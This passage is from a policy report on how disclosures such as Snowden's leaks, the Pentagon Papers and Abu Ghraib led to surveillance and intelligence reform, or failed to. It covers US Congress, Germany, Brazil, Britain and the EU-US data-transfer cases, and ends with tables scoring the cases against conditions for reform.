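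Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform, and he opposes any renewal this year without major changes. Demand Progress and 26 other groups urged leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). In *EFF to Congress*, Guariglia (2026) warned that supporters might attach it to a government funding bill instead. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the defence bill passed the House by only 216 to 212 in July, as Democrats objected to the war in Iran and Republicans had tied the bill to an unrelated one on voter identification.

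Legislators are also debating without the FISA court's March opinion, which the law required officials to release by mid-September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, suggests that the opinion could strengthen the case for reform. By early December, officials had still not published it, and Congress had not renewed the law.

### What the leaks changed and what other causes changed

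Both powers would expire on set dates unless Congress renewed them. Some of these dates fell before June 2013, which allows a rough comparison.

| Deadline | What the public had learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215, 2011 | Press reports of a call database, but nothing official about Section 215's role | Four-year renewal, unchanged |
| Section 702, 2012 | The law's text, but little about its use | Five-year renewal, unchanged |
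| Section 215, 2015 | Snowden's documents | Ban on bulk collection |
| Section 702, 2018 | Snowden's documents | Six-year renewal, modest changes |
| Section 702, 2024 | The same, and the FBI's improper searches | Two-year renewal, limits on FBI searches |
| Section 702, 2026 | The same | Lapse, with collection continuing |

The leak made a decisive difference to Section 215, but it was not enough by itself. A deadline in 2011 had changed nothing while the program was secret. After the leak, reformers still lost in 2013 and 2014, when the existing law would have continued if they failed. In 2015, McConnell needed a new law to keep the power from expiring, and an appeals court ruling made possible by the leak had weakened his position.

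The NSA might have dropped the program even without the leak. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had already proposed ending it because it cost too much for what it produced. But the proposal had not reached the director, Keith Alexander, and former officials thought he would have rejected it. Even if he had agreed, a later director could have reversed an internal decision and restarted the program.

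The leak explains much less of what happened to Section 702. Americans learned from it how the law worked, and it led to the publication of court opinions and statistics, without which the FBI's misuse might have stayed secret. Yet Congress renewed the law fairly comfortably in 2018, when Snowden's documents were the main evidence against it. Opposition became strong enough to tie a vote on requiring warrants only after the FBI's conduct had angered both Republicans and Democrats.

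Political disputes then turned that opposition into a lapse of Section 702 in June 2026. Trump's quarrel with the FBI had helped shorten the 2024 renewal, moving the next deadline up to 2026, and his choice of Pulte lost the law Democratic votes just before it expired. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal even after the lapse, until Trump paused the nomination of Jay Clayton to replace Pulte. If a different appointment could have saved the law, the lapse is poor evidence that Congress had finally acted on Snowden's 2013 disclosures.

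## Reactions of allies and other foreign governments

The changes Congress made after 2013 mostly protected Americans. The NSA mainly targets foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections and, while abroad, are generally not covered by the US Constitution's limits on searches. Many of them turned to their own governments. Exposing a surveillance program therefore also affects diplomacy, because foreign leaders have to tell angry voters what they knew and what they will do about it.

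Those leaders usually have intelligence agencies that work with the Americans and want to continue. In recent years Germany prevented several planned terrorist attacks only because foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). A chancellor can condemn American eavesdropping while her own agencies rely on the intelligence it produces, so public protest is poor evidence that cooperation has suffered.

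### Merkel's phone

In October 2013, *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Her number had been on a target list since 2002, three years before she took office, according to documents described in DW's *US denies Obama knew of spying*. The Intercept later reported that she was one of 122 foreign leaders in an NSA database, which listed more than 300 references to her in intelligence reports and transcripts.

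German Chancellor Angela Merkel protested that "eavesdropping among friends is simply not done". President Obama told her that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but he did not say whether it had in the past. German officials went to Washington hoping for an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other, but never got one.

German prosecutors opened an investigation into the NSA's alleged surveillance of Angela Merkel in 2014 and dropped it a year later because, DW reports, they considered the claim "unprovable in a court of law". They had no original NSA document. Techdirt's *German Investigation Into NSA Surveillance Of Angela Merkel Dropped* (2015) suggested that Merkel had decided to repair relations with Obama. Both explanations could be right, since the United States was unlikely to supply the missing evidence and Germany had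 little to gain from demanding it.

The German government took its harshest step in July 2014, when it told the CIA's senior officer in Berlin to leave. Snowden's disclosures were only part of the reason, because investigators had just caught an employee of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, selling documents to the CIA.

### What the German inquiry found about Germany

All four party groups in the Bundestag, the German parliament, backed the motion *Establishment of a committee of inquiry* (2014). The motion proposed a committee of eight members to examine spying since 2001 by the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

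The committee soon learned that the BND had been helping the NSA. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, BND staff searched intercepted satellite traffic for "selectors" that the NSA supplied, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They tried to remove selectors aimed at Germans but paid much less attention to those aimed at other Europeans. Over the years they rejected nearly 40,000 selectors, many of them belonging to European governments and institutions.

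The German government, which had protested against the NSA's spying, let a special investigator read the list of rejected selectors but refused to show it to the parliamentary committee. The opposition parties, the Greens and the Left, sued for the list, but the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016, partly because disclosure could have damaged cooperation with American agencies. The affair had already interrupted that cooperation in May 2015, when the BND stopped passing internet data from Bad Aibling to the NSA because the NSA would not justify each selector. The BND had resumed by early 2016.

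The BND had also spied on the United States. Der Spiegel's *Spying Scandal German Intelligence Also Snooped on White House* describes documents listing just under 4,000 selectors aimed at American targets between 1998 and 2006. German media reported in 2014 that the BND had recorded a call by Hillary Clinton while she was secretary of state; government sources said it had picked up the call "by accident", according to DW's *Clinton's phone 'hacked'* (2014).

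That explanation looked weaker in January 2026, when the newspaper *Die Zeit* reported that the BND had listened for years to Obama's calls from Air Force One. heise online's *Eavesdropping among friends is okay* compared the report with Merkel's complaint. The BND exploited faulty encryption without permission from Berlin, according to bb.lv's *German Intelligence Spied on Obama's Air Force One Calls for Years* (2026). Merkel may therefore have been sincere in 2013, although Christian Flisek, a Social Democrat on the committee, had blamed her office for a practice of "not wanting to know anything".

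The committee's final report of June 2017 ran to more than 1,800 pages but reached few clear conclusions (Chase, 2017, *Committee on NSA spying presents final report*). The governing parties published it without the approval of the Greens and the Left. The chairman refused to release the two parties' 450-page dissent because he said it contained secrets. Snowden never testified, because the government would not promise him safe passage.

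### Germany legalises, then reforms

By then parliament had amended the law, in December 2016, to give the BND its first statutory basis for intercepting communications between foreigners abroad. The BND could do so for purposes such as gathering information "of significance for foreign and security policy", without a specific suspicion or a court order, according to GFF's *BND Act on worldwide mass surveillance*. The law shielded EU institutions but gave no special protection to journalists and lawyers outside Germany.

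The hacker association CCC complained that the law legalised what the BND had been doing illegally for years. In *Three years NSA inquiry committee*, Meister called the outcome a "massive upgrade" of surveillance.

GFF, a civil-rights group, helped foreign journalists challenge Germany's foreign-surveillance law, and they won in May 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the German state must respect the privacy of telecommunications everywhere, including those of foreigners in other countries (*In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance*, 2020). The ruling gives a Brazilian reporter in São Paulo a constitutional right against German eavesdropping, though the reporter has no such right against eavesdropping by the NSA.

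The judges allowed mass interception to continue, accepting that a government needs foreign intelligence, but gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write a narrower law. It had to limit the volume of data and the area covered, define the purposes of surveillance, protect journalists and lawyers, and provide continuous independent oversight. The replacement law created the Independent Control Council, where former senior judges approve important measures before they begin. This law is too recent to count as lasting reform, but the ruling makes it harder to undo, since an ordinary majority in parliament cannot overturn a constitutional right.

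In November 2026 the German parliament widened the intelligence agencies' powers again. The BND may now act against threats as well as report on them, for instance by shutting down the servers of foreign state hackers. The government cited Russian sabotage and wanted to depend less on American tips. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that ministers said the Control Council would gain responsibilities, while the Left said oversight would get worse. *BND und Verfassungsschutz* (Rath, 2026) reports that the Left and the far-right AfD both warned of a new "secret police".

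Konstantin von Notz, a Green who had been one of the inquiry's fiercest critics of surveillance, told parliament in September that the BND should be allowed to do things the law still forbade, but he opposed much of the plan for domestic intelligence. His position suggests how much the war in Ukraine had changed the German debate since 2013.

### Brazil and the United Nations

In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo reported that the NSA had monitored President Dilma Rousseff's communications and the state oil company, Petrobras. Spying on an oil company was hard to explain as counterterrorism. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington planned for October and told the UN General Assembly that the spying broke international law.

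President Dilma Rousseff pressed Brazil's Congress to pass the *Marco Civil da Internet*, a bill on internet users' rights that had been under discussion since 2009. Her government added a clause that could have forced foreign companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Google and other companies opposed the clause, engineers doubted that it would keep the NSA out, and legislators dropped it. Rousseff signed the law in April 2014. It protects users' privacy and requires internet companies to treat all traffic equally, but also makes them keep connection records for up to a year so that investigators can obtain them.

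Brazil's *Marco Civil* regulates companies. It neither ended nor authorised the surveillance that Snowden exposed, and no Brazilian law could bind the NSA. It also did not restrain Brazil's own spies, although the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had reported in November 2013 that they had once followed American, Russian and Iranian diplomats.

Brazil and Germany proposed a UN resolution, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2013. An early draft described surveillance abroad as a possible human-rights violation. The United States and its closest allies objected, and the final text expressed concern only about the "negative impact" of surveillance on human rights. The resolution is not binding, but it led the UN to appoint an independent expert on privacy in 2015, and human-rights lawyers still cite it.

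### Britain's rulings and the Investigatory Powers Act

Snowden had exposed Britain's own programs, so its government had no reason to protest. GCHQ tapped undersea cables and stored the traffic, keeping the content of messages for three days and metadata for thirty. It shared much of this material with the NSA. The government had also made the *Guardian* destroy its copy of the files. British witnesses told the German inquiry that Snowden had caused far less of a stir in their country, according to the Bundestag (2016).

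Campaign groups took GCHQ to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, often in secret. In February 2015 it ruled against an agency for the first time, holding that GCHQ's access to the NSA's material had been unlawful because the public could not know what rules governed it. The tribunal held that the arrangement became lawful once officials described some of those rules during the case. In October 2016 it similarly found that the agencies' bulk collection of telephone records had been unlawful for more than a decade, until ministers admitted the practice in November 2015.

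GCHQ thus lost mainly because its rules were secret, and could fix this by publishing them. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 did the same on a larger scale, openly authorising bulk interception, bulk collection of communications records and hacking. It also let ministers order internet companies to keep, for a year, a list of the services each customer used. The House of Commons passed the bill by 444 votes to 69.

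The act plainly legalised existing practices, but it also introduced a requirement that a senior judge approve interception warrants, except in emergencies. Previously, a minister's approval was enough. The judge reviews the minister's reasons instead of making a fresh decision, so the check is weaker than it sounds. Still, it limits the agencies from outside and was in force ten years later, a modest but lasting reform in a law that expanded surveillance.

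In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's earlier bulk interception system. It found three faults: nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms to be used, and staff needed no prior approval for terms linked to a particular person. The system also did not adequately protect journalists' sources. But the court accepted bulk interception itself, provided there were safeguards at every stage. Britain had already replaced the law in question, so the ruling led to adjustments, and bulk interception continued.

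### How a complaint about Facebook reached American surveillance

European law on exporting personal data gave foreigners more leverage than any of these protests. A company may freely send Europeans' data to another country only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects the data adequately. Anyone whose data a company exports can complain to a regulator, and the case may reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. By striking down the Commission's decision, the court can make business harder for thousands of American companies, even though it cannot order the NSA to do anything.

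In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, filed a complaint that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where, according to Snowden's documents, the NSA could obtain it. He did not have to prove that anyone had read the data, a requirement that had defeated most challenges in American courts.

| Agreement | Years | Companies taking part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
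| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | More than 4,000 | Struck down in *Schrems I* |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | More than 5,300 | Struck down in *Schrems II* |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | More than 3,700 | Upheld in 2025, with an appeal pending |

The court struck down both earlier agreements because American surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and legal remedies, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). In 2015 it objected to laws that gave officials general access to the content of messages and gave people no way to go to court. The United States then offered written assurances and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. In 2020 the court held that Section 702 still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could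 not give orders to the intelligence agencies.

Companies could still use standard contracts that required the data to be protected, but they had to check whether American law made those protections ineffective. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on such contracts.

President Biden's order of October 2022 was the main American concession. It limits electronic spying to listed purposes and requires it to be necessary and proportionate. The president may add purposes to the list, in secret if he thinks secrecy is needed. Europeans, but not Americans, can complain through their national regulator to a civil-liberties officer in the US intelligence directorate, and then to a new Data Protection Review Court. Complainants do not have to show that the NSA collected anything, but the court tells them only that it either found no violation or ordered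 a remedy, not which.

The Commission approved the new arrangement in July 2023, and Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found the review court independent enough and, according to Baker McKenzie, accepted that court's oversight after bulk collection without requiring a judge to approve the collection first. Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* quotes the judges' reminder that the Commission may suspend or repeal its decision if American law changes.

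Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to annul the arrangement, according to the notice published on EUR-Lex. A commentator quoted by Euronews (2025) said that court had a "two out of two strike rate" against such agreements. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considered the arrangement politically fragile even after it was upheld.

The legal basis of the EU-US data-transfer framework has since become less secure. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, points out that the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. President Trump has also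 dismissed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the 2022 order invited to review the complaints system. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urges the courts to reverse the dismissals.

Officials on both sides deny that the framework is in danger. In November 2026 the Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the *Slaughter* ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). She is right about the FTC, but the review court is part of the Justice Department. Its independence rests on an executive order that the president can change, so noyb's broader objection remains.

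European regulators have asked the Commission to review the framework, and Schrems is preparing another challenge. By early December the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal. Section 702 has lapsed, but a court ruling allows collection to continue until March 2027, and the privacy group EPIC has sued for the ruling's release (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

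### Encryption and the location of data

American technology companies also had reason to worry about losing foreign customers. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Both companies encrypted those links, and Microsoft announced similar measures. Encryption made secret tapping harder, but the companies could still read the messages and hand them over if legally ordered to.

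End-to-end encryption goes further because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. WhatsApp finished rolling it out to all its users in April 2016. That month James Clapper said that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. The NSA produced that estimate and did not publish its reasoning, but it is believable that Snowden sped up the spread.

In early 2025, Britain used the Investigatory Powers Act to demand access to encrypted files that people had stored with Apple. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest form of encrypted storage from British customers.

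Storing data in Europe offers limited protection, because since 2018 American law has explicitly required US companies to hand over data they control wherever it is stored. Microsoft tried to avoid this by letting a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom control access to its German data centres, but stopped taking new customers for the service in 2018. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

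After the *Slaughter* ruling, Schrems urged the EU to phase out American cloud services, according to Sævold's *Ny dom sår tvil om amerikansk sky* (2026). Microsoft has instead sided with the Commission, and the Court of Justice has allowed it to help defend the EU-US data transfer framework against Latombe's challenge, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

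### What foreign distrust cost the United States

American companies lost some foreign government contracts early on. In December 2013 Brazil chose Sweden's Saab over Boeing for a fighter-jet order worth about $4.5 billion. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances, though Saab's bid was also cheaper and offered to share more technology. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a network contract with Verizon, citing the ties between American companies and intelligence agencies.

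The wider commercial damage seems to have been much smaller than people feared. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, forecast that US cloud companies might lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. But European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, as American companies grew faster. Some customers surely left, but most seem to have cared more about price and quality than about surveillance.

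Techdirt thought the spying had hardened German opinion against a planned EU-US trade agreement, noting that Germans supplied half of the two million signatures on a petition against it. The talks stalled in 2016, but opponents also objected to food standards and special courts for investors, so surveillance was at most one of several causes.

The leaders' protests faded fastest. Rousseff visited Washington in June 2015 and said she trusted Obama's assurances, and the BND resumed full cooperation with the NSA within months of breaking it off. Encryption probably hindered the agencies more, because it made some of their collection harder regardless of what diplomats agreed. The data-transfer cases also continued after the anger of 2013 had faded, because Schrems could bring them without a minister's support and the judges had no intelligence partnership to protect. The cases gave Europeans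 a right to complain and left American companies in legal uncertainty for more than a decade, but they did not stop the NSA's surveillance of foreigners.

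## When disclosure produces lasting reform

Congress restricted wiretapping after the 1974 leak and banned the bulk collection of call records after the 2013 leak. After the 2005 leak, however, it authorised most of what the press had exposed, and many other disclosures changed no law. Political scientists have studied why legislators ignore intelligence agencies and what makes them start paying attention. Their theories suggest conditions for reform that can be tested against these cases.

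### Why legislators usually look away

Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, assumes that members of Congress want to be re-elected. Serving on an intelligence committee "just doesn't help you get elected", she told Good Authority, a political science website. Voters pay little attention to intelligence oversight, and secrecy keeps members from describing their work. The people who do care about it live all over the country, whereas farmers are concentrated in states such as Iowa, whose senators have to learn farm policy. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

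Congress has also made oversight harder. The House limits how long members may serve on its intelligence committee, and the Senate did so until 2005, so members often left soon after learning the subject. The intelligence committees can recommend cutting a program, but other committees provide the money, and agencies appeal to them instead. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart concedes that such counts leave out phone calls from staff and plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing.

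McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave a kinder explanation of legislators' apparent neglect of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work to look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups check on agencies and complain, and it acts when they do. They argue that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because complaints lead them to problems that voters care about. This preference may not be universal, since Loch Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, cites data suggesting that police patrols had become the more common of the two in domestic policy.

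Fire-alarm oversight depends on people noticing a problem and reporting it. People who live beside a polluting factory can smell the smoke, but a telephone customer cannot tell that the NSA has her call records. Almost the only people who can raise the alarm about a secret program are insiders, who may go to prison for it. If McCubbins and Schwartz are right that Congress relies mainly on such alarms, leaks matter far more in intelligence than in other fields.

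### Shocks and policy windows

Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee, built on the alarm idea. In his account, a scandal or failure sets off an intense investigation, followed by a period of careful patrolling and some new laws. Attention then lapses until the next shock. His *A shock theory of congressional accountability for intelligence* lists twelve major congressional initiatives between 1974 and 2006 and traces eleven of them to five shocks. He estimates that legislators spent about six of those 31 years on intensive investigation.

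The response depended on the type of shock. Two of the five shocks were scandals: the CIA's domestic spying, and the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels against the wishes of Congress. The other three were failures: the Ames spy case, the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons. All seven initiatives that followed the scandals tightened control or oversight. The four that followed the failures, including the Patriot Act, aimed to strengthen intelligence or organise it better. So Congress may well respond to a shock by giving the agencies more power.

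A shock is hard to define. Johnson suggests several weeks of coverage in leading newspapers, with at least a few front-page stories. The *New York Times* ran 200 stories on the CIA between June and December 1974. But in 2006 he doubted that the warrantless wiretapping story would qualify, despite extensive coverage, because Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and resisted an inquiry. If an event counts as a shock only when Congress reacts, the theory cannot be disproved, because any event that Congress ignored would be excluded.

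Snowden's leak fits the theory badly for the opposite reason. Slick (2018), a former CIA officer, notes in his review *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* that the leak produced months of front-page stories but only a modest law. A Cato Institute commentary goes further and calls the law "weak and ineffectual". That understates the law's effect, because its ban did end the program. By contrast, Manosevitz (2018), a CIA analyst, thinks in *Spy Watching* that cases such as Iran–Contra and the call records show oversight working, since Congress dealt with them. But Congress did so only after someone outside it had exposed them.

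John Kingdon's 1984 theory is about timing and applies to all kinds of policy. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the theory describes three separate "streams": problems competing for attention, proposals for solving them, and political conditions. A policy window is a brief chance for "policy entrepreneurs" to join all three. These people may be public campaigners or, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds, little-noticed analysts and academics.

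Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), so it helps to have a solution ready before the problem becomes urgent. DeLeo and his co-authors report criticism that researchers who use the theory give the same terms different meanings, and it is easy to conclude that a window was open once a law has passed.

Together these theories suggest eight conditions that should make reform more likely:

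- victims at home, who can vote and complain;
- conduct that is clearly illegal;
- documents that officials cannot dispute;
- an investigator who can compel testimony or see the secret files;
- a divided government or a weakened president;
- a vote that legislators cannot put off, usually because a law is expiring;
- a powerful ally, such as an industry;
- no fresh attack.

Zegart's work suggests that the victims and the ally are factors in lasting reform, since both give legislators a reason to care. Johnson adds divided government and shows how much investigators add to the first news reports. The unavoidable vote and the absence of an attack come from Kingdon's focus on timing.

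### Abu Ghraib and the CIA prisons

The treatment of prisoners after 2001 is a hard test, because the victims were foreigners and many Americans thought them dangerous. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, a soldier at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, gave Army investigators a disc of photographs showing American guards abusing naked and hooded prisoners. He used an official channel, so he was a whistleblower but not a leaker. The public first saw the photographs on 28 April, when CBS broadcast copies it had obtained. Military courts eventually convicted 11 soldiers, all enlisted.

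Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam, responded to the Abu Ghraib scandal with an amendment banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere. It also held the Defense Department to the interrogation methods in the Army's existing field manual, so McCain did not have to write a new standard. Vice President Cheney wanted an exemption for the CIA, and the White House threatened a veto. But the Senate had voted 90 to 9 to attach the amendment to a military spending bill, and retired generals supported it. President Bush gave way in December 2005, and the Detainee Treatment Act became law 20 months after CBS broadcast the Abu Ghraib photographs.

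The *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, while Congress was debating Senator John McCain's amendment on the treatment of detainees. The story probably helped McCain, though the Senate had voted for his amendment a month earlier. The resulting Detainee Treatment Act held the military to the Army's interrogation manual but left the CIA free to use other methods. In 2007 Justice Department lawyers decided that the agency could still keep a prisoner awake for up to four days. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to limit the CIA to the manual's methods, but President Bush vetoed it.

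President Obama closed the CIA's secret prisons by executive order in January 2009, but a successor could have reversed the order. The Senate Intelligence Committee then spent years reviewing CIA files and published a summary of its findings in December 2014. In November 2015, ten years after the *Post*'s story, Congress limited every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual. That law was still in force ten years later, but it is an uncertain case of lasting reform because no judge or other outsider approves interrogations in advance.

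Dana Priest, who wrote the *Post*'s story, says in CJR's *Did the Pentagon Papers matter?* (2016) that its mention of "Eastern Europe" was enough to set off inquiries in Europe, which eventually identified Poland, Romania and Lithuania as hosts of the prisons. She adds that terrorists attacked none of the three countries, although officials had warned of retaliation.

### Strong evidence and little change

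Few leakers have supplied better evidence than Daniel Ellsberg did with the Pentagon Papers, and Congress already had a bill it could use to respond. The government's power to draft soldiers was due to expire on 30 June 1971, and senators who opposed the Vietnam War were trying to attach a withdrawal date to the renewal. They lost one vote by 55 to 42 three days after the first instalment of the papers appeared. On 22 June the Senate voted 57 to 42 for withdrawal within nine months if North Vietnam released its prisoners, but negotiators from the two houses removed the deadline.

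When the Pentagon Papers were published, American troop numbers had already fallen to less than half their 1969 peak, and President Nixon kept to his own timetable for withdrawal. Congress did not forbid further combat in Indochina until 1973. Priest credits the Papers with a lasting change in press freedom but finds that they did nothing to reduce secrecy. They also seem to have had little effect on war policy, partly because they exposed earlier presidents' decisions rather than a program that Congress could end.

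The WikiLeaks releases of 2010 were larger and just as authentic. They embarrassed many officials, but they covered hundreds of subjects, and no group of voters or legislators united behind one demand. The clearest official response was the executive order that created insider-threat programs.

Mordechai Vanunu's case shows how little documents can achieve on their own. A former technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear centre, he gave the London *Sunday Times* dozens of photographs taken inside it. Experts who examined his material estimated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, far more than outsiders had assumed. Before the newspaper published his account on 5 October 1986, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, lured him from London to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage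 in a closed trial. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country.

Israel neither confirmed nor denied having the weapons, and its policy did not change. Parliament held its first open debate on the subject in February 2000, more than 13 years after Vanunu's disclosure, and it lasted less than an hour. Almost everything that might have helped the disclosure produce reform was missing. The program broke no Israeli law that anyone could enforce, it had no obvious victims, and most Israelis wanted the protection. The United States, the one ally that could have applied pressure, had quietly accepted the arsenal since 1969.

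### Australia's Afghan Files

In July 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published the Afghan Files, a series based on secret military documents about Australian special forces. David McBride, a military lawyer, had supplied the documents, which described the killing of unarmed Afghan men and children.

In November 2020, an official inquiry reported credible information that 25 Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, none of them in the heat of battle. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led the inquiry and could compel soldiers to testify. The government set up a special office to investigate crimes, and the office brought its first murder charge in 2023.

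The government prosecuted McBride over the same years. He pleaded guilty in November 2023, after a judge barred him from arguing that his duty to the public justified the disclosure. He was sentenced to five years and eight months in prison in May 2024. His supporters pointed out that he had gone to jail before any of the soldiers accused of murder.

Brereton's inquiry began in 2016, a year before the broadcasts, so the Afghan Files cannot have caused it, though they may have made it harder to suppress. McBride's aims also differed from what the public assumed. He had been worried that commanders were investigating soldiers too readily for political reasons, but the journalists saw a more serious story in his documents. No major law limiting the special forces followed. That matters less because murder was already a crime, and the obvious remedy was to prosecute it.

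### Scoring the cases

The scores below are judgments, and readers could reasonably disagree with several of them. In the documents column, "partly" means investigators obtained the documents later. Snowden's leak has two rows because Congress treated the two programs so differently.

| Disclosure | Victims at home | Clearly illegal | Strong documents | Powerful inquiry | Divided government or weak president | Unavoidable vote | Powerful ally |
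|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CIA domestic spying, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vanunu, 1986 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Iran–Contra, 1986 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Abu Ghraib, 2004 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| CIA prisons, 2005 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
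| Warrantless wiretapping, 2005 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Snowden: call records, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snowden: Section 702, 2013 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Afghan Files, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The table omits new attacks because they would not distinguish the cases, since the United States suffered none on the scale of September 2001 between any of these disclosures and the law that followed. There is some evidence that fear matters. The Senate blocked the call-records bill in November 2014, when Islamic State was killing American hostages, and passed it seven months later.

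The total scores do little to explain which disclosures led to lasting reform. The call records case has the highest total, and Congress did ban that program, but Iran–Contra and the Pentagon Papers have similar totals and very different results. Two conditions explain more than the others. Each time Congress clearly restricted an agency, the conduct was illegal or close to it, and an official inquiry had seen at least some of the secret files. Inquiries can also clear a program, as the oversight board largely did with Section 702.

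The two programs Snowden exposed are the closest case in this report to a controlled experiment, because the same leaker revealed both through the same newspapers in the same month. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' call records, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found unauthorised, but in 2018 it renewed Section 702, which targets foreigners. The comparison is imperfect because officials also had much better evidence that Section 702 was useful, and by 2018 one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

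Divided government seems to matter more for starting an inquiry than for passing a law. A Democratic Senate investigated agencies under a Republican president in 1975, and Republicans blocked a similar inquiry in 2006. But FISA passed when Democrats held both Congress and the White House, and the Detainee Treatment Act passed when Republicans did. This partly supports Zegart, who expects oversight to be weak whichever party is in power.

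Deadlines force legislators to act, but not necessarily in favour of reform. In 2008 the lapse of a temporary law hurried Congress into legalising most of the wiretapping program. Industry can also help or hinder reform. Telephone companies sought and won immunity in 2008. In December 2013 eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, began a joint campaign for limits on surveillance because they feared losing customers. The reformers of the 1970s succeeded without such industry support.

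### How long the laws took

| Disclosure | Law | Months | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib, April 2004 | Detainee Treatment Act, December 2005 | 20 | Banned cruel treatment of prisoners |
| Call records, June 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, June 2015 | 24 | Banned bulk collection |
| Warrantless wiretapping, December 2005 | FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | 31 | Legalised most of the practice |
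| CIA domestic spying, December 1974 | FISA, October 1978 | 46 | Required court orders for wiretaps |
| Iran–Contra, November 1986 | Intelligence oversight law, August 1991 | 57 | Required written presidential approval of covert action |
| CIA prisons, November 2005 | Defence authorisation law, November 2015 | 120 | Held the CIA to the Army's interrogation manual |

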